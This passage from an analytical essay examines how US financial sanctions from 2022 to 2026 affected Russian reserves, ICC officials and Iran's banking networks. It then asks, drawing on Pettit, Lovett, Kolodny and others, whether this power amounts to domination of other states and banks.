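Germany had put Rosneft's German subsidiaries under state trusteeship in September 2022. The subsidiaries owned shares in three refineries, including the one at Schwedt that supplies much of Berlin's fuel. The German government ran them and Rosneft had no say, but Rosneft was still their legal owner, which made banks and suppliers nervous. Germany therefore had to ask Washington for a licence covering companies that Germany controlled. Washington granted one that initially ran until October 2026.

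Bulgaria's only oil refinery, at Burgas, belonged to Lukoil. In November 2025 the Bulgarian parliament gave a state-appointed manager the power to run and sell it, and OFAC then issued a licence that let others keep trading with the refinery until April 2026. The same month, Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, obtained a one-year exemption for Russian energy on a visit to Washington. Both countries are US allies, and they kept their fuel supplies only with American permission.

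Lukoil tried to sell all its foreign assets. Gunvor, a trading company based in Switzerland, withdrew its offer in November 2025 after the Treasury called it the Kremlin's puppet and said it would not get a licence. Lukoil reached a deal with Carlyle, an American investment firm, in January 2026, but the search for a buyer continued. Lukoil and its possible buyers needed a Treasury licence even to hold talks, and the Treasury extended it for short periods. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported an extension in October to 21 November, and Industrial Info Resources' *Deal in the Works for Sale Lukoil's Non-Russian Global Energy Assets* reported another to 19 December.

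Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *US-led group reaches deal to acquire Lukoil's global assets* that an American-led group agreed on 25 November 2026 to buy Lukoil's global assets. They include businesses in Bulgaria, Romania, Africa and the Middle East. The US Treasury could reject buyers for refineries in other countries. Bulgaria or Romania might turn down a buyer under their own laws, but they could hardly choose one that Washington had refused to license. It would be unfair to infer from the sale that the United States imposed the sanctions so that Americans could buy Lukoil's property cheaply.

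### Europe keeps the reserves and borrows instead

Europe, however, had the stronger position on the frozen reserves. Until December 2025, all 27 EU governments had to agree every six months to renew the freeze, so any one of them could have forced the EU to give the money back. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that this danger became more pressing once the EU was considering a loan based on the assets.

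The European Commission wanted to give Euroclear zero-coupon bonds, which pay no interest, in exchange for the Russian cash. The EU would then lend the cash to Ukraine, which would repay it only if Russia paid reparations. On paper Russia would still have its claim against Euroclear, so supporters could say the plan was not confiscation. Belgium feared that sanctions would end before Russia paid. Euroclear would then owe Russia a huge sum that it no longer had in cash, and Belgium might have to rescue it. The Belgian prime minister, Bart De Wever, had earlier warned that confiscating the reserves would be "an act of war".

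EU governments took two decisions within a week:

- On 12 December 2025 they replaced the renewable freeze with one that has no fixed end. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) rests on Article 122 of the EU treaty, a clause for economic emergencies that allows decisions by majority vote. No single government could now release the reserves.
- At a summit that began on 18 December they dropped the Commission's loan for the time being and agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion for 2026 and 2027, which the EU would borrow on the markets. Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia would bear none of the cost. According to The Sofia Globe's *EU to provide 90B euro loan to Ukraine for 2026 and 2026*, Ukraine has to repay only after Russia compensates it, and the EU reserved the right to use the frozen assets for repayment.

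Even some lawyers with no sympathy for Moscow criticise the first decision. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the freeze is foreign policy, for which the treaty requires unanimity, and that the EU exceeded its powers by treating it as an economic emergency. Russia's central bank sued in the EU's General Court on 27 February 2026. According to Interfax's *CBR challenges regulation blocking its assets in EU court* (2026), it complained that the regulation also bars the enforcement of court judgments over the assets. A Moscow court ruled for the bank against Euroclear in May and rejected Euroclear's appeal in July, but EU law does not recognise such judgments.

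Euroclear's *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026) put the sanctioned Russian assets on its balance sheet, including private ones, at €202 billion. These assets earned €2.3 billion in six months. The EU takes most of these profits for Ukraine, and the G7 agreed in October 2024 to use such revenue to repay $50 billion of loans to Ukraine. The legal reasoning is that Russia was never entitled to this income, because it arose only from the freeze.

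In August 2026 a senior EU official said that governments had no appetite to reopen the question of the reserves themselves, according to The Brussels Times' *EU* (2026). But Sweden, the Netherlands, Spain and Poland wrote to Brussels the same week asking to reopen it. The Insider's *EU renews work on plan to use frozen €200 billion* (2026) reported that by September the Commission was working on the question again, with Germany now leading the countries in favour. One idea was to move the assets from Euroclear to a new EU body, so that Belgium would no longer carry the legal risk. In late November Fenin and Sechkin (2026), citing a single unnamed source, wrote in the Russian newspaper Izvestia that the assets might go to an international organisation. The reserves were still at Euroclear, and no agreed peace terms had decided their future.

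An American peace plan leaked in November 2025 would have put $100 billion of the frozen money into American-led reconstruction projects in Ukraine, with half of the profits going to the United States. Part of the remaining frozen money would have gone into joint American and Russian investments. But experts cited by DW say the United States can decide only about assets under its own jurisdiction. Washington needed European agreement to spend the reserves in Brussels, even though it could stop a German refinery from getting paid.

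### A just cause and no neutral judge

Defenders of the freeze say it was a collective answer to a clear wrong. In March 2022 the UN General Assembly condemned the invasion by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions. International law allows countermeasures, which are normally illegal acts that a state may take to make another state stop breaking the law or pay for the damage. A freeze suits this purpose better than confiscation, since governments can reverse it.

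Lawyers disagree about whether countries that Russia did not attack may take countermeasures on Ukraine's behalf. No court or UN body authorised the freeze in advance, and the governments that imposed it were also arming one side in the war. China and others object to sanctions imposed without the Security Council's approval.

This objection is weaker than it sounds when applied to the Security Council, because Russia has a veto there and a rule that only the Council may act would protect it from any penalty for any war. The General Assembly is a better test. In November 2022 it called for a mechanism to make Russia pay reparations, but only 94 countries voted in favour, with 14 against and 73 abstaining. Caprile and colleagues thought the Assembly was unlikely to authorise confiscation. Many governments evidently thought Russia was in the wrong but did not want to endorse what the West might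 do about it.

Those governments did have some informal influence. The briefing by Caprile and colleagues includes the risk that China and Saudi Arabia would sell European government bonds among the arguments against confiscation. Kyrgyzstan cannot make Europeans hesitate in this way because it does not have hundreds of billions to invest.

The freeze could be fully justified and still involve domination. Suppose a strong man in a village without police catches a burglar and locks him in a shed. He may be right to do so, but the villagers still live at his mercy if they couldn't stop him from locking up somebody else next week. By the definition used here, a just purpose can justify using a power, but the power is still domination unless those subject to it have effective control over it.

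No rule restricts the power to freeze reserves to use against aggressors. If one did, a state could stay free of that power by not invading its neighbours. But Afghanistan had not invaded another country when, in August 2021, the United States blocked about $7 billion belonging to its central bank because the Taliban had taken Kabul.

The best argument that the freeze was less dominating than other American sanctions is that a freeze on this scale required the EU, Britain and Japan as well as the United States. For almost four years, any EU member could also have used its veto to end the EU's part of the freeze. None of these governments answered to Russia or to third countries, so those subject to the power did not control it. Needing so many governments to agree did make it much harder to impose a freeze on a whim, but the EU gave up part of that protection when it abolished the veto in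 December 2025.

The order of December 2023 had no such protection. One president signed it, and his Treasury decided how broadly to interpret it. It threatened banks in countries that had not attacked Ukraine, and many of the payments those banks refused were legal where they did business. Ukraine's defence may justify this, since some of the payments were for missile parts. Even so, a bank in Istanbul had no more control over the order than Banco Delta Asia had over section 311.

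## US sanctions on court officials and on Iran's remaining bankers, 2025–2026

Most of America's allies took part in freezing Russia's reserves. In 2025 many of the same governments protested when President Trump used financial sanctions against the International Criminal Court. When the Treasury began a new campaign against Iran in August 2026, it announced deadlines for other countries to meet.

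### Judges on the sanctions list

The International Criminal Court in The Hague tries individuals for war crimes, crimes against humanity, genocide and aggression. At the start of 2025 it had 125 member states, not including the United States or Israel. In November 2024 its judges issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, over the war in Gaza. On 6 February 2025 Trump declared a national emergency under the 1977 act and accused the court of "illegitimate and baseless actions" against the United States and Israel. He also objected to its investigation in Afghanistan, which had covered American personnel.

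The United States argues that a treaty cannot give the court power over citizens of countries that never joined it. The court claims jurisdiction over crimes committed on its members' territory, whatever the suspect's nationality. National courts try foreigners on the same basis, so the court's general claim is hard to dismiss. Its decision to count Palestine as a member is more controversial.

OFAC put the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, on its sanctions list in February 2025. The administration added four judges in June, two judges and two deputy prosecutors in August, and two more judges in December, bringing the total to eleven officials. It openly gave the judges' rulings as its reason. Some of the judges had allowed the Afghan investigation in 2020, and others had approved the warrants for the Israeli leaders. The two judges listed in December had voted three days earlier to reject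 an Israeli appeal, so the earlier listings had evidently not stopped the court from ruling against Israel.

The day after Trump's order, 79 member states, including France, Germany and Britain, issued a joint statement supporting the court. Trump had already sanctioned Khan's predecessor, Fatou Bensouda, and one of her colleagues in 2020, and President Biden lifted those sanctions in 2021.

### What a listed judge loses in Europe

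The sanctions hurt the judges much more by cutting them off from everyday services than by freezing their American property, which has little effect on a judge who owns none. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, told Le Monde that Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts, and that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, lost her credit cards, and Amazon's voice assistant stopped working for her.

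These companies were obeying primary sanctions, which forbid Americans to serve a listed person anywhere in the world. Guillou said some banks outside the United States also closed the accounts of people on the list. American law did not clearly require this for euro accounts in Europe. But Trump's order allows the Treasury to list anyone who materially assists a listed official, and a cautious bank might treat providing a current account as assistance.

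Guillou asked the EU to extend its blocking statute to these sanctions, but the European Commission had not done so by the end of 2025. Under the rules from the Telekom case, the extension would have made it riskier for a French or Dutch bank to drop a judge as a customer. It would have done less to keep judges' credit cards working, because the big card networks have American parent companies that must follow American law.

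The best-known and most disputed loss was that of Khan's email account. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled his email address and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never ceased or suspended its services to the court, but that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. Microsoft thus denied cutting off the whole court, which the AP had not alleged, and did not say who had disconnected Khan. It later told The New York Times that the decision to suspend his email had been made in consultation with the court, and that it had not suspended the accounts of the four judges sanctioned in June.

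So Khan seems to have lost the account, though perhaps with the court's agreement. Either way, the court had to worry about its other staff, because its office software came from Microsoft, which must comply with American sanctions. In October 2025 the court confirmed that it would replace that software with openDesk, an open-source package from a German state-owned company.

### Operation Economic Outcast

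Operation Economic Outcast, the US campaign against Iran, began during a war. The United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran struck ships in the Strait of Hormuz to block Gulf oil and gas exports, and the US Navy began to blockade Iranian ports in April (Shalal 2026, *US Treasury says its moves to isolate Iran's economy are working*). A ceasefire had failed by the time Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent launched the operation on 24 August.

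The law firm Debevoise listed the first measures in Debevoise's *Operation Economic Outcast* (2026):

- OFAC named five more sectors of the Iranian economy, namely digital assets, technology, gold, aviation and shipping. It can now freeze the American property of anyone it finds to be operating in them.
- It sanctioned new people, companies and ships in several countries, about 60 in all.
- It suspended five general licences, which are standing permissions. They had allowed personal remittances to Iran, academic exchanges, some teaching, conferences and sport.
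- It warned foreign shipowners that they could face sanctions for taking insurance from Iranian bodies in the Strait of Hormuz, or even for answering their questions in return for safe passage.

Bessent also said that "every country has a defined timeline" for shutting down activities that the United States had identified. For example, he said every branch of Bank Melli, the Iranian state bank from the Telekom case, had to close. The government published few of these timelines, so outsiders cannot tell which countries agreed to or missed them. On 30 August, before a meeting of G20 finance ministers, he told the Associated Press, "This is going to be financial violence if we have to" (*US plans to sanction another bank in effort to clamp down*, 2026).

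The American law firm Debevoise, however, found "only limited new sanctions" behind the sweeping rhetoric and thought the campaign relied on diplomatic pressure and threats. The *Trade Compliance Flash* from Miller & Chevalier, another American law firm, said the five sectors added little legal power because foreigners already risked sanctions for almost any business with Iran. For example, OFAC had sanctioned Iranian cryptocurrency exchanges that same summer, before it named digital assets as a sector. None of the first 60 or so listings relied on the new sectors. Miller & Chevalier thought the sectors signaled whom OFAC would go after next, and that the delay gave companies a chance to leave Iran first.

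Suspending the licences had a more immediate effect, though mainly on ordinary Iranians who were not under sanctions, such as parents who received money from a daughter in California. The licences had already excluded anyone on OFAC's list. Miller & Chevalier noted that American sanctions on North Korea, Cuba and Russia all still allow personal remittances. OFAC left the licences for food, medicine and internet services in place.

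The early verdict on the campaign was fair at the time but became dated in September, when OFAC listed two banks. One was in Türkiye and, according to *Treasury Severs Iranian Regime’s Financial Lifelines in Türkiye*, gave Iran critical access to international banking. The other was Russia's VTB, which the Treasury accused in *Operation Economic Outcast Sanctions Major Bank Helping Iran Evade Sanctions* of helping Iran evade sanctions. The United States had already frozen VTB's American property and barred Americans from dealing with it in February 2022, so the bank had little dollar business left to lose. The new listing would matter more if Washington made peace with Moscow, because VTB would remain under the Iran sanctions even if the Russia sanctions were lifted.

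Press releases and headlines often treated proposals and sanctions alike, but they have different legal effects:

| Date in 2026 | Target | Measure | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 August | Five sectors of Iran's economy | OFAC determination | Immediate, but penalties need a further decision |
| 24 August | About 60 people, companies and ships | OFAC listing | Immediate |
| 24 August | Five general licences | Suspension | Full effect from 8 September |
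| 28 August | Banque Misr's branches in the UAE | FinCEN rule under section 311 | Proposal |
| September | A bank in Türkiye | OFAC listing | Immediate |
| September | VTB | OFAC listing | Immediate |
| 23 November | More than two dozen exchange houses, front companies and people | OFAC listing | Immediate |
| 2 December | United Bank Limited's branches in the UAE | FinCEN rule under section 311 | Proposal |

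### Banque Misr and the 103 companies

Bessent had promised that the United States would sanction a financial institution by the end of the first week. Instead, on 28 August, FinCEN proposed a rule against the five United Arab Emirates branches of Banque Misr, a large Egyptian state-owned bank.

The Treasury says Iran gains access to dollars through "shadow banking." According to Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions Two Dozen Iranian Exchange Houses and Front Companies* (2026), exchange houses in Iran run thousands of front companies, mostly in Dubai and Hong Kong. To pay a supplier in Hong Kong, for example, an exchange house might use a Dubai trading company with no visible Iranian owner. The company opens an account at a local branch of a foreign bank and asks it to send dollars. The branch passes the payment to its correspondent bank in New York, which sees one trading company paying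 another and has no obvious reason to stop it.

The U.S. Treasury's *Iran's Access to UAE Banks Targeted Under Operation Economic Outcast* estimates that Banque Misr UAE handled about $1.8 billion between January 2024 and June 2026 for 103 companies, which it describes only as "potentially" part of Iranian networks. The notice named only three of them, according to *FinCEN Banque Misr UAE* (2026), a guide by Didit, a company that sells identity checks, so it is hard for outsiders to test the estimate. Didit also reports that roughly $520 million of the total moved in the last twelve months of the period. On these figures, the monthly average fell from about $71 million in the first year and a half to about $43 million in the last year, so the business was already shrinking when FinCEN acted.

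If FinCEN makes the rule final, American banks will no longer be allowed to hold correspondent accounts for the branches. They will also have to take reasonable steps to keep the branches' payments out of the accounts they hold for other foreign banks. Otherwise, Banque Misr UAE could send its dollar payments through another foreign bank's account. The branches could still do legitimate business in other currencies as long as no American institution took part. But Miller & Chevalier expected the rule to severely limit the branches' international payments, including some with no direct connection to the United States.

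FinCEN does not seem to have finalized the rule by early December 2026. *Egypt-UAE Banking Ties Tested by US Sanctions Threat* (Njiraini, 2026) still described it as a threat in mid-November. Didit called it a proposal on 26 November but had not checked the official docket for later action.

On 22 September, nine days before the deadline for comments, Banque Misr announced a preliminary agreement to hand its UAE branches to the National Bank of Egypt. *Banque Misr's UAE branches are set to move* (Ata, 2026) reports that the bank attributed the transfer to changes in international banking markets and a review of its overseas operations. Njiraini says that it agreed to the sale to avoid the consequences of the American threat. The timing supports this explanation, since the bank had operated in the UAE for more than 50 years and decided to leave within a month of the proposal. However, both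 banks belong to the Egyptian state, so Egypt would keep the branches. Samriddhi Vij, an analyst Njiraini interviewed, thought a commercial motive was also possible.

### How other governments responded

Egypt did not publicly challenge the Treasury's right to act. Its central bank and foreign ministry contacted the American side, and the central bank stressed that the measure affected only dollar business at the UAE branches, according to Business Today Egypt's *US restricts Banque Misr UAE unit over Iran-linked transactions*. Banque Misr (2026) noted that FinCEN had only proposed the measure and promised to reply within the comment period.

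The UAE went further in accommodating Washington. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Statement regarding Branches of Banque Misr operating in the UAE* (2026), issued the next day, announced an urgent forensic examination of the period and companies in question. It also told banks in the country to respect the laws of any state whose financial institutions they use, so in effect the UAE's own regulator now asks them to observe American law when they send dollars. The central bank was already considering what to do with the branches if the United States cut them off. A few days later, the UAE and Egyptian central banks assured customers in a *Joint statement* that the branches were operating as usual.

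But the UAE's conduct is poor evidence of mere submission, because it had motives besides fear of the Treasury. Iran had carried out extensive strikes on Emirati territory that year, and in August the UAE announced a halt to all trade and financial transactions with Iran. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, argued in *Following Up on the First Warning Shot in Operation Economic Outcast* that the UAE might therefore welcome a long Treasury campaign against Iranian money in Dubai. It also suggested that the Treasury chose a slow section 311 proposal to give Banque Misr time to correct itself and other banks time to notice.

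The United States treated China more gently than China's share of Iran's oil trade would suggest. Miller & Chevalier noted that the first listings included some Chinese shipowners and small companies but avoided the major buyers of Iranian oil, such as the independent refineries known as teapots. The United States may have been saving sanctions on those buyers for negotiations, or it may have feared Chinese retaliation. China had already rejected much of the legal case for pressure on Iran. When France, Germany and Britain used a clause of the nuclear deal to restore UN sanctions on Iran in September 2025, China and Russia declared the move invalid.

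Nobody in Europe built another INSTEX because the EU had reinstated its own sanctions on Iran's oil and central bank a year before Operation Economic Outcast, leaving European companies little Iranian business to protect. In October the Treasury said it was coordinating the campaign with the EU, Britain and the Gulf states, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Treasury Highlights Post on Iran-Focused Operation Economic Outcast* (2026). The Treasury had an interest in saying so, and "coordinating" could mean anything from joint planning to brief contact. OFAC also listed a cooking oil refinery in France, one of the first targets, and gave its business partners time to wind down their dealings.

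On 2 December, a hundred days into the campaign, Bessent said that it had halted Iran's oil trade and driven its currency to a record low. The Treasury had sanctioned 185 more entities, 66 individuals and 31 vessels, including some in Türkiye, China and the UAE. The currency had just hit a record low, but because the navy had been blockading Iran's ports since April, nobody can say how much of this the sanctions achieved. Shalal reports that Iran's foreign ministry called the measures a "crime against humanity" and said that international law obliged other countries not to apply them.

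The same day, FinCEN proposed to cut off the UAE branches of a second foreign bank, Pakistan's United Bank Limited. The Treasury estimated that the branches had processed more than $775 million for suspected Iranian fronts since January 2024. It also accused one employee of guiding Iranian networks past the bank's checks, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Cutting UAE Branches of Pakistan's United Bank Limited* (2026). OFAC sanctioned the employee immediately, but the bank has 30 days from the notice's publication to comment.

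### Comment periods

The comment period is the only one of the American checks that comes before a measure takes effect. It applies to section 311 rules, and anyone in the world may comment, including a foreign government. It does not apply to OFAC listings, and the bank in Türkiye never had a comment period.

FinCEN has often finalized proposed bans after receiving comments. It proposed cutting off Iraq's Al-Huda Bank in January 2024 and published the final rule that July (FinCEN 2024). It took about as long with Cambodia's Huione Group in 2025, and that ban took effect on 17 November. At that pace, a final rule on Banque Misr would come in early 2027, so the lack of one in December is weak evidence that FinCEN has decided against the ban.

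A proposal can also harm a bank before the comment period ends. After FinCEN proposed the same measure against ABLV, a large Latvian bank, in February 2018, depositors withdrew their money. Within two weeks, with almost two months left for comments, the European Central Bank declared that ABLV was failing. Banque Misr, by contrast, kept its branches open and had time to arrange a sale.

### Petitions to OFAC

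Anyone on OFAC's list can petition for removal, whatever their nationality, without paying a fee or going to court. They can argue that OFAC had too little evidence or that circumstances have changed. OFAC decides the petition itself and has no deadline.

The Treasury says in its notices that sanctions are meant to "bring about a positive change in behavior", not to punish. This makes some sense for a bank, which can close suspicious accounts. But a judge cannot change a ruling she gave in 2020, and could only promise to rule differently in future, which no honest judge would do.

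Kimberly Prost, one of the listed judges, was the first ombudsperson for the UN's al-Qaeda sanctions, from 2010 to 2015. She reviewed requests from people who wanted to be removed from the UN list. From 2011, her recommendation to remove someone took effect unless every member of the sanctions committee opposed it or the Security Council took over the case. OFAC has no independent reviewer of this kind.

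Diplomacy can sometimes get sanctions eased or lifted when a petition might not. In July 2025 the United States sanctioned Alexandre de Moraes, the Brazilian judge in charge of former president Jair Bolsonaro's trial. It lifted the sanctions in December, after relations between the two governments had improved. In May 2025 FinCEN also made an exception to its 2006 ban on the Commercial Bank of Syria (FinCEN, 2025), after Syria's government had fallen and Trump had decided to ease sanctions on its successor. A government with something to offer can therefore help its citizens or banks, but it has to bargain for relief that it has no right to demand.

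### American courts

Foreigners can also sue, usually by arguing that the Treasury exceeded its legal powers or acted arbitrarily. Judges generally defer to the government on national security, and the government may show them classified evidence that the other side never sees. A foreign citizen abroad has at best weak claims under the US Constitution. Foreign states can sue too, but a federal appeals court held in 2002 that they have no constitutional right to due process.

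A bank can win in court against a section 311 rule and still gain little. In August 2015 FBME, a Tanzanian-licensed bank that did most of its business in Cyprus, persuaded a federal judge to suspend such a rule the day before it would have taken effect, partly because FinCEN had not shown the bank enough of the unclassified evidence. FinCEN corrected its procedure and reissued the rule in 2016, and the same judge upheld it in 2017. By then Cyprus had revoked the licence of FBME's branch there. Banco Delta Asia got its rule repealed through a settlement, but only after 13 years.

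Americans have had more success in challenging sanctions and tariffs in US courts. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine barred the government from enforcing the sanctions on the court against two American human rights advocates who wanted to keep working with the prosecutor's office. She found that Trump's order probably violated their freedom of speech. Her ruling protected the two advocates but left the foreign officials they wanted to talk to on the sanctions list. American companies and states also won the Supreme Court case against tariffs under the 1977 act.

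### Congress

Many foreign governments lobby Congress. Members can question officials or delay legislation a president wants, but the president can veto a resolution to end the national emergency that the sanctions depend on. Congress has also tended to push for more sanctions, as it did over Iran's central bank in 2011.

The sanctions on the International Criminal Court are a rare case in which Congress declined to act. The House of Representatives passed a bill requiring them in January 2025, but Senate Democrats blocked it on 28 January. Trump did not need the bill to impose sanctions, and signed his own order nine days later.

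## Whether this financial power is domination

Foreign governments and banks depend on American sanctions decisions that they cannot reliably stop. Well before the United States had its present sanctions powers, scholars were asking how such dependence affects a country, starting with trade in goods.

### From trade dependence to domination

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman studied how Nazi Germany had used trade to gain influence over south-eastern Europe. One of his examples was Bulgaria, which by 1938 did more than half its trade with Germany but accounted for less than 2 per cent of Germany's trade. Either government could stop the trade, but doing so would have hurt Bulgaria far more. Hirschman concluded that a country gains more influence from its power to interrupt trade when its partner benefits more from that trade and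 would take longer to replace it. Germany could often get its way without threatening anyone, because Bulgarian exporters who relied on German buyers already wanted good relations with Germany.

Hirschman was mostly describing trade between two countries, whereas the United States can also disrupt trade between Iran and India. Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy, came closer to describing this kind of power in *States and Markets* (1988). She distinguished relational power, by which one state gets another to do something, from structural power, by which a state shapes the arrangements that everyone else has to work within. Finance was one of her four main structures, along with security, production and knowledge. A state with structural power can affect people it has never dealt with, such as a German firm that pays its supplier in Dubai in dollars even though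 no American told it to.

Hirschman and Strange explain how a country gains power over others, but not when that power makes the others unfree. Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that people are unfree when someone else can interfere with their choices at will. Lovett turned this into a general theory in 2010, with three conditions for domination: dependence, unequal power and arbitrariness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later dropped unequal power because of the argument that two equally matched gunslingers dominate each other. The test used here follows the later version, so two great powers might dominate each other.

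Pettit at first applied his idea only to individuals, but from 2010 he extended it to relations between states in what he called a republican law of peoples. Buckinx, Trejo-Mathys and Waligore, in *Domination and Global Political Justice*, write that he proposed as remedies international institutions where states have to give each other reasons, and coalitions of weak states that stand up to a strong one. Wood (2015), in *Republican International Relations*, thinks that Pettit's premises require much more. In his view, a small country next to a large one is free only if the large one would be penalized for interfering. He sees two ways to guarantee this, making all states equally powerful or putting them under a global state, and he rejects the first as unworkable and wrong.

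The political theorist Cécile Laborde gave more weight to poverty and structures, arguing that some global inequalities deny people basic capabilities and leave them open to domination. Enroth's *On the Uses of Republican Theory* quotes her case for "curbing or neutralizing the power of dominant states". Her concern fits the Afghan central bank's frozen $7 billion better than Total's gas field, because poor Afghans had far less to fall back on than Total's shareholders.

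In 2013, Alexander Lanoszka applied republican ideas to alliances and other international hierarchies. He asked whether subordinate states can leave peacefully and whether anything limits the leading state's power. States seem able to leave the dollar peacefully, since they can invoice in euros without American permission, but a state that leaves on its own remains exposed to American financial power. Iran remained within reach after it stopped selling oil in dollars, because its customers' banks still needed them. The firmest limits on this power are those that American institutions set for themselves.

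### Kolodny's challenge

In *The Pecking Order* (2023), the philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that republican theorists have misidentified what is wrong with having a master. He thinks the real complaint is subordination, which means ranking below another person, and that mere exposure to someone's will is a different and less serious matter. He also objects that by republican standards everyone is always dominated, since other people could always band together against them.

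Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, replies that this conflates two kinds of possibility. It may be possible *for* an existing agent to interfere with you, or it may only be possible *that* such an agent will come to exist. Only the first is domination. In his example, a café full of racists dominates a newcomer if each racist knows that the rest would back him up in driving the newcomer out. If each is hostile but doesn't know what the others think, the group does not yet have that power.

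This reply works well for American sanctions. OFAC already exists, has the legal power to add people to sanctions lists, and knows it has that power, so we don't have to imagine strangers banding together.

Kolodny's own idea leads to different conclusions. As Pettit describes it, only natural persons can be subordinated, and only to other natural persons, so neither Iran nor Banque Misr can have this complaint. A judge of the International Criminal Court might have it against the officials who decide whom to list, because Kolodny regards the state as "other people" behind the robes and badges. But subordination also requires that the stronger person use the power or welcome having it, or that the weaker one submit.

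Suppose the United States has not sanctioned a judge, but she knows that it could, and she rules exactly as she would if it couldn't. She has not submitted to its power. If US officials also regret having that power and never use it against her, then she is not subordinated on Kolodny's view. She is still dominated on Pettit's view, because she can keep her credit cards only as long as the United States allows it.

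Pettit is defending his own theory against a rival, but he seems right about this kind of case. Nicolas Guillou, the French judge who lost his hotel booking in France, would have just as much to complain about even if everyone at OFAC regarded him as an equal. Pettit does not count every exposure as a grave wrong, but he thinks domination is clearly objectionable when it threatens basic liberties. These include managing one's own affairs, getting hold of material resources and making contracts, all of which are hard to do without a bank.

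### Four relations

The United States has threatened or used its power in all four of the relations below, so all four meet the second condition, a capacity to interfere. They differ in how much those subject to the power would lose by doing without the system, and in whether they can make using that power harmful to the United States.

| Relation | Cost of doing without | Control over American decisions | Verdict |
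|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Iran | High, because Iran's customers need dollars | Some bargaining power, no dependable penalty | Domination |
| United States and EU over the nuclear deal | Very high for large companies, lower for governments | Governments could have retaliated but had not prepared to | Domination of companies, and of governments in this one matter |
| United States and Russia | Low for dollars alone by 2022, high for all Western currencies | Russia could retaliate but not prevent a freeze | Weak for the United States alone, stronger for the coalition |
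| United States and a small state's bank | Often the bank's survival | Petitions and lawsuits that can take years | Domination in its clearest form |

**Iran** has few dollar accounts left for the United States to close, so the United States has used up some of its power to cut Iran off. But Iran still depends on refiners in India, banks in China and exchange houses in Dubai, many of which the United States can threaten. Iran can also hit back, as it showed in the Strait of Hormuz in 2026. Wood's test, however, is whether the stronger state expects a penalty for interfering, and the prospect of Iranian retaliation has not deterred American presidents from adding sanctions. Iran influenced the policy by negotiating in 2015, but it lost most of what it had gained when a new president left the agreement.

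**The EU** is the hardest of the four to judge. European governments could have retaliated against American companies in 2018 but did not. If a power to interfere can dominate a state without being used, then their unused power to resist should presumably have protected them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Lovett's distinction between latent and merely possible teams. The students in a lecture hall are a merely possible team. They could drive the professor out if they all stood up at once, but no student has reason to expect the others to join in, so the professor can ignore the possibility. A latent team has already solved this coordination problem, or is about to. In 2018 the EU's governments were more like the students, because they shared a policy on Iran but had no agreed plan for punishing the United States. Washington could safely ignore what they might have done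 together, so their strength gave them little control.

This domination was limited to one matter. As Wood notes, an employer may dominate workers on the job without having special power over them at home. The United States could decide whether large European companies stayed in Iran, but it had no comparable power over European schools or pensions.

Russia held few dollars by 2022, so the coalition that froze its reserves is a better candidate for the dominating agent than the United States alone. In 2020 this coalition was perhaps only a group of states that could have acted together. But it imposed the freeze within days of the invasion of Ukraine, so by early 2022 its members probably had a good idea of what the others would do.

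The freeze is also awkward for republicans because they want states like Russia to be penalised for interfering with weaker ones. If Wood is right that a weak state is free only when a stronger one would be penalised for interfering with it, then Ukraine's freedom requires someone to be able to penalise Russia. The same power can therefore dominate Russia and help protect Ukraine from domination. Wood's solution is a global state answerable to both countries.

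**A small state's bank** meets all three conditions to a high degree. Macau's government could take over Banco Delta Asia and protect its depositors, but it could not restore the bank's access to dollars.

The United States' financial power is therefore most dominating where the other party is small and dependent. A large state may be dominated only in some matters, or mainly through its companies. Saying that the United States dominates "other states" is misleading because it suggests that they are all in the same position.

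### The right to refuse to deal

Defenders of sanctions can reply that nobody has a right to use another country's banks. A shopkeeper who turns away a customer does not dominate him, and a country that closes its payment system to foreigners may just be keeping its property to itself. Pettit makes a similar concession about borders, doubting that a state dominates foreigners in any straightforward sense when it refuses them entry.

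But American sanctions include more than refusals. When a New York bank declines to open an account for an Iranian company, it refuses to deal. When it freezes $10 million already on its way to a supplier in Dubai, it stops someone from using their own money. And when the Treasury threatens a bank in Istanbul over a payment in lira, the United States is not a party to the payment. For Pettit, a credible threat to remove or replace one of a person's options is interference, and that covers the choice the United States forced on Total.

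Pettit's account of basic liberties offers one way to draw the line, because it includes only liberties that everybody can exercise at the same time. Pettit extends this to states, which should have liberties "that they can each simultaneously enjoy" (quoted in Enroth). Countries can all decide whom their own banks serve, but they can't all decide whom everybody else's banks serve, because their orders may conflict, as the orders to SWIFT did in 2018. By this standard, the objection justifies a large share of primary sanctions but hardly any secondary ones.

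Even an ordinary refusal can be an exercise of domination if the other side has no alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Tom O'Shea's work on medical care, where a sick or disabled person may be at the mercy of someone who can simply refuse to help, such as a driver who could give them a lift. States rarely depend on the dollar to that degree, but a bank in a small trading centre may.

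A related objection is that banks and governments took up the dollar freely. Many of them did, but that only settles how the relationship began. A sailor may sign on willingly and still be at the captain's mercy once the ship is at sea. Wood adds that an agreement without force is not enough to rule out domination if the weaker side had no suitable alternative when it agreed. The power has also grown since many users joined. (Whether continued use of the dollar amounts to consent is a separate question.)

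### Power under law

The United States exercises this power within legal limits. Lovett's earlier work makes the strongest argument that such limits are enough to prevent domination. He held that power is no longer arbitrary once effective and publicly known rules constrain it, even if the people subject to it had no part in making them. He imagined a ruling group that agrees to write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them. The rules still favour the rulers, but everyone else at least knows what to expect.

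Some sanctions meet Lovett's standard much better than others. BNP Paribas knew the rule it was breaking, but a foreign bank knows much less about whether the Treasury will call a payment "significant". The Treasury can also change its definitions, as it did in June 2024.

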